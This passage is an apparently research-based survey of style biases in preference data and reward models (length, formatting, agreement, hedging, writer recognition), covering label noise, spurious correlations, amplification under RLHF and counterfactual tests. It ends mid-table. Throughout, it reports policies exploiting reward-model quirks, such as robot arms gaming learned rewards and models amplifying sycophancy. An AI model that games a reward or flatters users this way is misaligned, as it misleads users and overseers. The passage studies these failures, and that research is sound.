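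Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, tested a prepared list of traits, including some that are harder to count, such as confidence and politeness. An AI annotator read 10,000 pairs of Arena responses from 2024 and, for each trait, picked the response that showed more of it. The researchers then scored how well its choices matched the human votes, multiplying kappa by the share of pairs in which it had picked a response. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, ahead of factual correctness at 0.11 and confidence at 0.10. The annotator's errors in judging correctness may have lowered that trait's score. The researchers measured each trait separately, so the scores for verbosity and formatting partly reflect the same responses.

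In MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses, the preference for verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert votes and 0.37 in both sets of non-expert votes. It scored 0.38 when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. Experts seem to have a weaker preference for length than non-experts, but they still have one. Replacing the human judges with GPT-4 Turbo would have made the preference slightly stronger.

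These traits leave much of people's voting unexplained. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used language models to find traits that differ between pairs of models, and those traits predicted 61% of human preferences on Arena. The full Compar:IA regression correctly classified only 64% of the votes it was fitted to, even though it also included a strength term for every model. A reward model can use many more features than these, including ones nobody has named.

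### Agreement and familiar wording

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used a regression on 23 features to predict which response people chose in HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. The regression was right on 71.3% of pairs it hadn't seen, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

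More recent work suggests that this preference varies a good deal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. People have good reason to prefer agreement when they are right, but a regression that records only agreement would not distinguish this from a preference for flattery.

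People may also favour wording that feels familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, calls this typicality bias and represents it as an extra term in the reward:

r(x, y) = true quality + α · log p(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, gives to the response. A positive α means that people rate more predictable text more highly than its quality warrants. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses with the same correctness rating from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, and tested whether the more predictable response tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

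The result depends on correctness being a good enough measure of quality. Equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and a clear explanation may well be more predictable than a muddled one. Some of what the estimate treats as bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for clarity.

### Bias or quality

Voters may reward a feature such as length for its own sake or for the better content that often comes with it, and a style coefficient doesn't separate the two. If voters prefer length itself, subtracting its effect makes the ranking fairer, but if they prefer longer answers because they are more complete, the adjustment penalises models for being thorough.

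When LMSYS introduced style control, it acknowledged that style and quality can be hard to separate. For example, a step-by-step explanation may improve an answer to a reasoning problem while also making it longer. Dubois and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit this by cutting responses short on prompts where a model does badly. The model would then lose mainly when its responses were short, so the regression would attribute those losses to length and give the model a better adjusted score. They added a small penalty on the length coefficient so that the regression would attribute such losses to the model first.

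Fradkin and colleagues found that longer responses win even when judged accuracy is equal, so people aren't choosing them just because they contain fewer errors. But equally accurate responses can differ in completeness, so controlling for accuracy only partly rules out quality as the reason. For example, their judge gave full marks to the answer "3" when someone asked for the cube root of 27, but a reader who wanted to know why could reasonably prefer a longer response.

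In the Compar:IA votes, extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning when responses were shorter than the median, but only 6% higher odds when they were longer. This pattern could arise if short responses often leave out something useful, or if voters simply dislike answers that look thin.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting for style makes the Compar:IA ranking agree better with tests that don't depend on votes, as it should if the adjustment removes a bias that hides models' real abilities. They compared three versions of the ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for the 38 models that appear in both. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after adjusting for length and language as well. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with all six other benchmarks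 they used, including tests of science, mathematics and programming.

None of the seven differences between the raw and formatting-adjusted rankings was statistically clear, and some comparisons had only ten models. The index also lacked scores for some of the models that moved furthest on Compar:IA's public leaderboard, including GPT-5.3. So the results don't show that adjustment makes a ranking worse, but they don't support the idea that it makes a ranking a better measure of capability either. Benchmarks of this kind also don't score how clearly an answer is explained, which may be part of what people are voting for.

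This is consistent with the improvement Dubois and colleagues found on AlpacaEval. They were correcting an AI judge to match human votes on Arena, which at that time included people's own preference for length. Their result suggests that the AI judge gave length more weight than people did, but doesn't establish how much weight length deserves.

Votes on counterfactual pairs could help separate bias from quality. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending them to arenas in September 2026. As Movva and colleagues point out, a reward model can learn a feature from the votes even if that feature didn't cause people's choices.

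## Why noisy labels and correlated features put style into the reward

A reward model can learn to reward style even when no voter cares about it. Random label errors, the difficulty of judging substance, and features that occur together all contribute to this. Training a policy can then turn a tiny reward for style into a dominant habit. The theory uses simplified models in which features add up to a score. Unless a source is named, the numbers in the examples below are invented to illustrate the size of an effect.

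### Random label errors

Suppose a fraction ε of labels flip at random, so that the losing response is recorded as the winner. If people prefer A with probability p, the chance that the label favours A is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.25, an 80% preference appears as 65%, and its lead over an even split falls from 30 points to 15. The number of labels needed to distinguish a lead from chance grows with the inverse square of the lead, so noise multiplies the data required by roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 1.6 at ε = 0.1, 4 at 0.25 and 25 at 0.4.

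Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a bound that grows at this rate for a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels. For each pair, it subtracts a share of the loss that the opposite label would give, then rescales the result so that the effects of the flips cancel on average. They tested it by training a small language model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected version 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. The correction requires an estimate of the flip rate and assumes that the rate is the same for every pair.

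Flips of this kind shrink the average difference between chosen and rejected responses by the same factor for every feature, including length and correctness. When reward gaps are small, the weights on all features shrink together, so style gains no weight relative to substance.

With limited data, however, label noise most obscures features that are rare or hard to detect. Suppose responses with headings win 60% of the time, as do responses with a certain kind of factual correction, but 10,000 pairs differ in headings and only 100 differ in the correction. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, both win rates fall to 55%. The margin of error is about one point for headings and ten points for the correction, so the reward model can still learn the preference for headings but can hardly distinguish the preference for the correction from chance.

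*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) gives guarantees for a wider family of methods, and these guarantees also depend on the noise rate and the amount of data. Real labelling errors are probably spread less evenly than in these noise models. Labellers are more likely to guess whether a difficult proof is correct than which response has headings, and those guesses weaken the signal for correctness but not the signal for formatting.

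### Reading substance with error

A reward model can detect headings almost perfectly but may misjudge whether an argument is sound. This difference is enough to give style a positive weight, even if people judge responses only by quality and never make mistakes.

To see why, let q be the difference in quality between two responses and s the difference in style, both with variance 1, and let r be the correlation between them. The reward model sees s exactly, but sees quality only through a reading, m, which equals q plus a random error of variance t. Its best linear prediction of q has these weights:

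weight on m = (1 − r²) / (1 + t − r²)

weight on s = tr / (1 + t − r²)

With a modest correlation of r = 0.3, the weights are as follows.

| Error variance t | Weight on the quality reading | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

If the reading is perfect, style adds no information and gets no weight. As the reading gets worse, style becomes a useful clue to the quality that the reading doesn't capture. At t = 4, the model can predict 20% of the variation in quality without style and 26% with it. A developer who chose the reward model that was most accurate on new pairs of the same kind would therefore choose the one that uses style.

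This becomes a problem when a policy trains against the score. At t = 4, raising true quality by one standard deviation adds 0.19 to the predicted quality on average, while adding one standard deviation of style adds 0.24. Adding headings is also usually easier than improving an argument. If the policy adds two standard deviations of style without changing the true quality, the predicted quality still rises by 0.49. Style was a useful clue because it correlated with quality in the training pairs, and that correlation no longer holds when the policy adds style alone.

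More labels of the same kind won't remove the weight on style, because that weight is the best one for those data. A reward model that measures quality more accurately would have a smaller t, and training pairs in which style and quality are less closely related would have a smaller r. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that a linear correlation such as r can miss nonlinear relationships. For example, length might help up to a point and then hurt, which a single r can't describe.

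Experiments with simulated robots show that a reward model can rely more on irrelevant features when it lacks information about substance. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a robot arm to feed a person. When the reward model had all the relevant information, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. When it couldn't observe the food, it put more weight on irrelevant joint angles and movements, and the success rate fell to 4%. The arm brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the robot could do the task without that information, but the reward model couldn't learn the right reward without it.

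Information can also be available but hard to use. In another task, a robot had to scratch a person's itch, and the reward model received all the measurements needed to work out whether the robot had done so. The policy still failed, even with more data and a larger reward model. It improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a direct signal that a scratch had occurred. Reward models for language models may have a similar problem with correctness, since the text contains every step of a proof but the reward model must still work out whether the steps are valid.

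The labels are also an imperfect measure of quality. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* distinguishes between being good, looking good to a careful judge, and looking good to a hasty one. If developers can only observe what looks good to a careful judge, a reward model that fits the labels perfectly will reproduce that judge's errors.

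### When correlation gives style a weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, calculate how much weight DPO gives a spurious feature when it has unlimited data. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of features and that reward gaps are small. For one feature of substance and one of style, each scaled so that its squared difference averages 1 across pairs, their result simplifies to

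weight on style ∝ (μ_s − kμ_c) / (1 − k²)

Here μ_s is the average amount by which chosen responses exceed rejected ones on the style feature, μ_c is the same difference for substance, and k measures how closely the two differences vary together.

Moya and colleagues conclude that style will generally get some weight if either μ_s or k is not zero. But the two terms in the numerator can cancel, so a correlation between style and substance doesn't always give style weight. Suppose k = 0.3 and μ_c = 0.5. If people choose purely on substance, chosen responses will have about 0.15 more style because the two are correlated, and the weight on style will be zero. This matches the first row of the table above, where the model measures quality perfectly. If chosen responses have 0.25 more style, the extra 0.10 gives style about a quarter of the weight of substance. That extra could come from labellers'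 taste for style or from aspects of quality that the model can't measure.

Moya and colleagues tested the theory by using DPO to train a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined each hotel's value, but irrelevant features, such as the building's age and lobby size, were correlated with that value in the training data. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on pairs like those in the training data, 74% when the correlation was removed, and 64% when it was reversed.

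In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with emoji. They took pairs in which the safer response always won and added emoji, usually giving the safer response more. They then added 500 randomly selected pairs designed to discourage the model from relying on emoji. On pairs where the safer response usually had fewer emoji, the model still favoured it only 59% of the time.

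These tests deliberately make the spurious feature a strong clue, and weaker clues may matter less than the linear theory suggests. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) examined language models that learned through reinforcement learning when to use tools such as search. When a superficial cue in the prompt matched the right choice of tool in at least 80% of training examples, it led the models to search unnecessarily on maths problems. The effect largely vanished at 70% or below. That experiment didn't use preference pairs, and it is unclear whether reward models have a similar threshold.

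### Features that comparisons cannot separate

If two features always occur together, adding more comparisons can't show which one people care about. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot choosing a box to hold toys. In every training comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model that looks only at colour would predict all of these choices correctly, but it would wrongly prefer a small red box to a large blue one.

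The same would happen if every thorough response in a dataset had headings and every thin one had none. A reward model could put a weight of 1 on thoroughness and 0 on headings, 0 on thoroughness and 1 on headings, or 0.5 on each, and it would predict the choices equally well. The labels don't determine which of these weightings the model learns, so the result may depend on which feature is easier to detect.

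When features occur together often but not always, more data helps separate their effects. In ordinary linear regression, this takes about five times as many observations for two features with a correlation of 0.9 as for two uncorrelated features, and about 50 times as many for a correlation of 0.99. Pairs that break the pattern, such as a thorough response without headings paired with a thin one that has them, are much more informative than pairs that follow it.

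Tien and colleagues call it causal confusion when a reward model relies on features that accompany success instead of those that produce it. They trained reward models for three simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons each. They calculated the labels from a known true reward, so the comparisons contained no human mistakes, and the models' inputs included everything that determined that reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Policy success with learned reward | Policy success with true reward |
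|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples brought the spoon towards the person's face from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and beyond it. In the reaching task, the arm happened to move slightly faster in successful examples. The policy made the arm spin at high speed, which earned a much higher learned reward than reaching the target.

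Both reward models did well on new comparisons because these showed the same kinds of behaviour as the training data. High accuracy was therefore a poor guide to what the policy would do. Tien and colleagues found that several kinds of labelling noise, including 10% flipped labels, led to much worse policies while accuracy stayed high. These experiments used robots with a few measured features, so the failure rates don't carry over to language models, but language model developers also check reward models mostly on responses that the new policy didn't write.

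Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same preferences, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. They also prove that this kind of fixed test data can't certify that a correction has removed a bias.

### Pooling people with different tastes

Labels can also depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who the labeller was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. It includes differences in labellers' tastes and instructions, and passing influences on their judgement.

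Hidden context, such as which labellers are in a hurry, can make a reward model favour a style that only a minority of labellers choose by. Suppose 70% of labellers judge only by content and 30% are in a hurry and always choose the formatted response. When a formatted and an unformatted response have equally good content, the careful labellers split evenly, so the formatted one wins 65% of the votes. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward of log(65/35), or 0.62, for formatting.

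Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of responses compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. Comparisons record which response each person prefers but not how much it matters to them, so the ranking can differ from one based on average benefit.

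Their example is a chatbot that advises students about college, whose users are mostly from high-income families. Suppose 80% of users find information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, slightly annoying, while the other 20% need it to afford college. If including the information loses 1 point for each user in the first group and gains 20 for each user in the second, the average gain is 3.2 points per user. A response with the information would still lose 80% of the votes against an otherwise equal response without it, so its reward would be 1.39 lower. A similar problem could arise with style if most readers mildly like heavy formatting and a few find it very hard to use.

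Pooling can be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks responses by average benefit if people's differences from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. Ordinary random noise can satisfy this condition, but a taste for emoji can't, because it affects only responses with emoji. They also prove that without such a condition, no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

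They also tested reward models on HH-RLHF, where some labellers chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer for 52% of prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. The combined labels didn't indicate which standard applied, so the reward model learned a compromise between the two.

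### How training enlarges a small bonus

A small reward for style can have a large effect on a policy. For the training objective with a KL penalty, the best possible policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the price of moving away from it. If responses that contain a certain phrase get a bonus b and otherwise earn the same rewards as responses without it, the odds of using the phrase are multiplied by exp(b/β).

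A bonus of 0.2 corresponds to winning just 55% of votes between otherwise equal responses. The table shows how this bonus changes the frequency of a phrase that the starting model uses in 1% or 20% of its responses.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 1% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 36% | 93% |
| 0.04 | 148 | 60% | 97% |

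The policy doesn't reproduce the split in the votes. If 54% of voters like emoji and 46% dislike them, the reward bonus for emoji is log(54/46), or 0.16. At β = 0.05, a model that started with emoji in 10% of its responses would end up using them in 73%.

The same formula also makes good content more common, but only if the starting model can produce it. Suppose the model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts. A bonus of 0.2 for correct solutions at β = 0.05 would raise that rate to about one in 1,800, while the same bonus for a phrase that already appears in 1% of responses would raise its use to 36%. Stylistic features are available on almost every prompt, so the policy can use them to increase its reward even where it can't improve its answers.

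*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general rule for when the bonus varies. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the starting model's responses. Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose a phrase adds 0.4 to the score in a tenth of the responses that contain it and subtracts 0.1 in the rest. It lowers the score by 0.05 on average, but at β = 0.05 its use would still rise from 1% to 75% of responses, almost entirely in responses where it raises the score.

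The paper also shows that the change depends on how much the starting model's responses already vary. When the pressure from the reward is weak, a habit's frequency rises by roughly p(1 − p) · b/β, where p is its starting rate. With b/β = 0.2, a habit that appears in half of responses rises by about five percentage points, while one that appears in 1% rises by only 0.2 points. The reward therefore has little effect on how often a model agrees with a user's false claim if the model almost never did so before training.

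The scale of the reward affects the policy because only the ratio b/β matters. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. Label noise can reduce amplification by shrinking the learned bonus. If a quarter of the labels flip, a 55% win rate appears as 52.5%, and the bonus falls from 0.2 to 0.1. At β = 0.05, the phrase that started at 1% would then reach only 6.9%. A developer who lowered β to make up for the weaker reward would undo this reduction.

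Best-of-n sampling has a firmer limit because it can choose only from responses the starting model has written. With n = 16, a phrase that appears in 1% of responses will be absent from all 16 about 85% of the time, so even a huge bonus can't raise its use above about 15%. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, but training runs may stop well before they reach the best possible policy. The exponential formula describes the policy that the reward pushes toward, and experiments on length have measured how far training moves toward it.

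## Controlled tests of reward models

Reward models allow a more direct test of style than collections of votes, because they can score any text, including both versions of a counterfactual pair. If the versions differ in only one feature, researchers can attribute the difference in score to that feature.

### Why researchers rewrite a response twice

Researchers usually ask a language model to write the counterfactual pairs. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o instructions such as "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change nothing else." GPT-4o changed the sentiment but also tended to correct typos. If a reward model scores text with typos lower, the score difference between the original and the rewrite reflects both the change in sentiment and the corrected typos.

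Reber and colleagues' solution is to have the language model rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original feature, and then to compare the two rewrites. If y is a response that has the feature, and Re(y, 0) and Re(y, 1) are rewrites without and with it, the two estimates of the feature's effect are

single rewrite: r(y) − r(Re(y, 0))

double rewrite: r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))

In the double rewrite, both texts have passed through GPT-4o, so both have had their typos corrected and the effect of proofreading cancels.

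The researchers tested single and double rewrites on film reviews, using a feature that shouldn't affect the score, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Across the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite error grew as the researchers added more typos, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

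Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The language model's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the feature's effect. Typo correction plausibly meets both assumptions. Length is harder, because a language model asked to lengthen a response often adds claims, and one asked to shorten it removes them. These changes depend on direction, so a second rewrite doesn't cancel them. There is also no objective standard for a good rewrite, and Reber and colleagues judged theirs by reading them.

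When the researchers applied the double rewrite to several leading reward models of 2024, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than the difference between the average scores of long and short responses. They suggest that much of the apparent length bias came from comparing average scores, which also counts the effect of anything else that long responses have in common. One of the models, from the South Korean company NCSOFT, had been designed to reduce length bias. The double rewrite showed less improvement than the comparison of averages did, and suggested that the model might now penalise complexity.

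### Comparing scores with human choices

An effect on the score isn't necessarily a mistake, because people may like the feature too. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected human judgements of the same counterfactual pairs. They used GPT-4o and the double rewrite to make 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

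Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority's choice as the human preference. They compared it with the choices of four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference pairs called Skywork, and of three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They report two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature.
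- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed least about structure, at roughly 15%. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so a strong preference alone doesn't establish a bias.

Disagreement was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. On Arena, though, people tend to vote for longer responses. This may be because the longer versions in this experiment were meant to add words without adding content. If so, Arena voters are partly rewarding the extra content in long responses.

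However, the human judgements of length were weak evidence. The published agreement rates imply that all three people chose the same response in only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time, or somewhat less if some of them declared a tie, so a majority of three is a poor standard for judging a reward model. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the more agreeable version about as often as people did, but still disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs. Random variation in the human votes could account for much of this disagreement. The language models acting as judges differed more clearly from people, choosing the agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

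Agreement was much higher on vagueness, where all three judges made the same choice in about 57% of pairs. But the judges were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expertise, and they knew what they were testing. In the example they publish, the vague version organizes its topics under labels while the specific version is in ordinary prose, so the reward models may have been responding partly to the layout.

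The jargon result is probably the most reliable sign of bias, because the judges were outsiders, they agreed somewhat more often than chance, and the gap of 27 percentage points is large even for a sample of 100 pairs.

### Tracing the preferences to the training data

To find out where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one response was structured, it was labelled as the preferred response 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

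The rise from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the reward models' choices doesn't necessarily mean that the models exaggerated the preference for structure. A reward model that had learned the 65.5% preference exactly would give structure a bonus of log(65.5/34.5), or 0.64 points. It would then score the structured version higher in every pair that was otherwise equal, for a skew of 100%. Skew measures how often a feature raises the score, not by how much, so it can't establish whether a reward model has exaggerated a preference in its training data.

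The labels explain the reward models' preference for length less well. The correlation between length and the label was about the same in the training data as in the experiment, where people usually chose the shorter version. The reward models may have learned this preference from features that accompany length, or inherited it from the language models they were built on.

Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature and the preferred response was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the models tended to favour these features while people slightly disliked them. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations and ignores their signs.

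### Newer reward models can penalise length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, so they could identify errors without human judges. Four of the models are recent, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth, from the OpenAssistant project, dates from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, an older language model.

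The test for length bias used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words on average). A language model then lengthened the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
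|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was much longer. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that was selected to discourage a preference for long responses and seems to have overcorrected.

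A reader might reasonably prefer the 171-word solution to the 477-word one, but a padded correct solution is still better than an incorrect one. Some of the drop could still be justified, because the longer solutions may also have been more muddled. The researchers produced them with a single rewrite by Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model.

On RewardBench 2, which has more varied prompts, the newer models gave longer responses higher scores. The correlations between score and length were between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model, though this may be partly because longer responses were better. Among 64 responses by one language model to the same prompt, the newer models' correlations were between −0.02 and 0.03 for maths problems and between −0.06 and 0.13 for general instructions. Their scores seem to depend very little on ordinary variation in length, but they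 penalise maths solutions stretched to almost three times their original length.

Some reward models combine separate scores for different qualities, including a penalty for verbosity. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that this penalty can cause a similar reversal, in which a shorter wrong answer scores higher than a longer correct one.

### Hedging, agreement and the order of options

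Fein and colleagues tested the effect of hedging by replacing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When they hedged only the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer models. On multiple-choice maths questions, Skywork-V2 Llama 8B preferred the confident wrong answer to the hedged correct one 73.5% of the time.

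If both answers are wrong, the hedged one should score higher because it is less misleading. On the same maths questions, Skywork-V2 Llama 8B preferred it only 0.7% of the time. The newer models generally favoured the confident version, although the Allen Institute model preferred the hedged one 62.6% of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions. A consistent penalty for hedging would encourage a policy to sound certain whether or not it was likely to be right. But these tests used one stock phrase, and reward models may score an answer differently if it explains what is uncertain and why.

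In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a reward model would favour high confidence on questions it could judge correctly and low confidence on the others. The correlation between the preferred label and the reward model's accuracy was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the DeBERTa model.

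To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues had the user suggest a wrong answer, using only questions that the reward model otherwise got right. With the suggestion, the rate at which reward models favoured the wrong answer ranged from 24% for Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B to 63% for the DeBERTa model. This is a more serious kind of sycophancy than the one Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, because it means favouring a wrong answer over a correct one, not just favouring a more agreeable tone.

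The order of options in the prompt also affected accuracy. When the researchers listed the possible answers in a sentence, the DeBERTa model was 37 percentage points more accurate on maths problems if the correct answer came last. The newer models tended to favour the first option. For Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, the difference was 24 points on maths problems but zero on a broader set of reasoning tasks, so a bias found with one kind of question may not appear with another.

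### Recognising which model wrote a response

A reward model may also learn to recognise the writing habits of particular language models. Fein and colleagues tested this on 4,800 responses written by 24 language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probability it assigned to a response than the other nine typically did, and compared this difference with the response's reward.

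The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1 in either direction, but some were stronger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of the Llama 2 chat models. The researchers didn't rewrite the same content in different models' styles, as a counterfactual test would, so differences in quality may explain some of these correlations. Qwen2.5 is newer than Llama 2, and responses that resemble Qwen2.5's writing may be better.

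Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found further evidence that reward models recognise writers. They trained reward models on PRISM, which contains responses from 21 language models, without including the writers' names. They repeated the training 25 times on different parts of the data, so that each preference pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. They measured how much the reward models memorised a pair by comparing how well they predicted its label when it was in the training data and when it was held out.

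Which language model wrote a response was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. When people preferred a response from a generally unpopular model, the reward models often predicted the wrong winner if the pair had been held out of training, but did much better if it had been included. They seem to have learned to favour certain models' writing and then memorised the exceptions. They also predicted that the longer or more complex response would win, and had to memorise cases in which people chose a brief one, sometimes a single word.

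The reward models also picked up traces of how researchers had recruited the participants. In the Community Alignment dataset, every response to a prompt comes from the same language model, so reward models can't use the identity of that model to predict which response people prefer. The reward models did noticeably worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Almost all these people had joined in a second recruitment wave designed to include more people with less education. Their English and the topics they discussed were no different from other participants', so Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised something specific to this group. Such memorisation can raise accuracy on test data from the same source without making the reward model better at judging responses.

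These reward models had only one billion parameters, although a scaled-down version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The researchers also inferred the causes from statistical associations, rather than by changing only the writer or only the participant.

Researchers can run a counterfactual test only for a feature they have thought of. Lamparth and colleagues list unexpected biases others have found, including one involving redundant whitespace. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to search for such biases automatically. The method generates possible explanations for a reward model's choices and keeps those that pass a counterfactual test. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six suspected biases in one reward model, including preferences involving redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

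### Setting style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer when the incorrect one has a more appealing style. It has 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, maths, programming and safety. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both a correct and an incorrect answer, so a reward model can't pick the correct one by recognising the better writer.

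The errors in the incorrect answers can be subtle. One correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, while the incorrect version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47. The incorrect answer's score rose to 4.66 when it included an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

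Every answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing each version of the correct answer with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons for each prompt, in three groups:

- In easy comparisons, the correct answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted.
- In normal comparisons, both answers have the same style.
- In hard comparisons, the incorrect answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted.

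A reward model that rated responses only by length and formatting would score 100% on the easy comparisons, about 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. The table shows results from the original 2024 tests and from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the paper that introduced the newer Skywork models.

| Reward model | Tested | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
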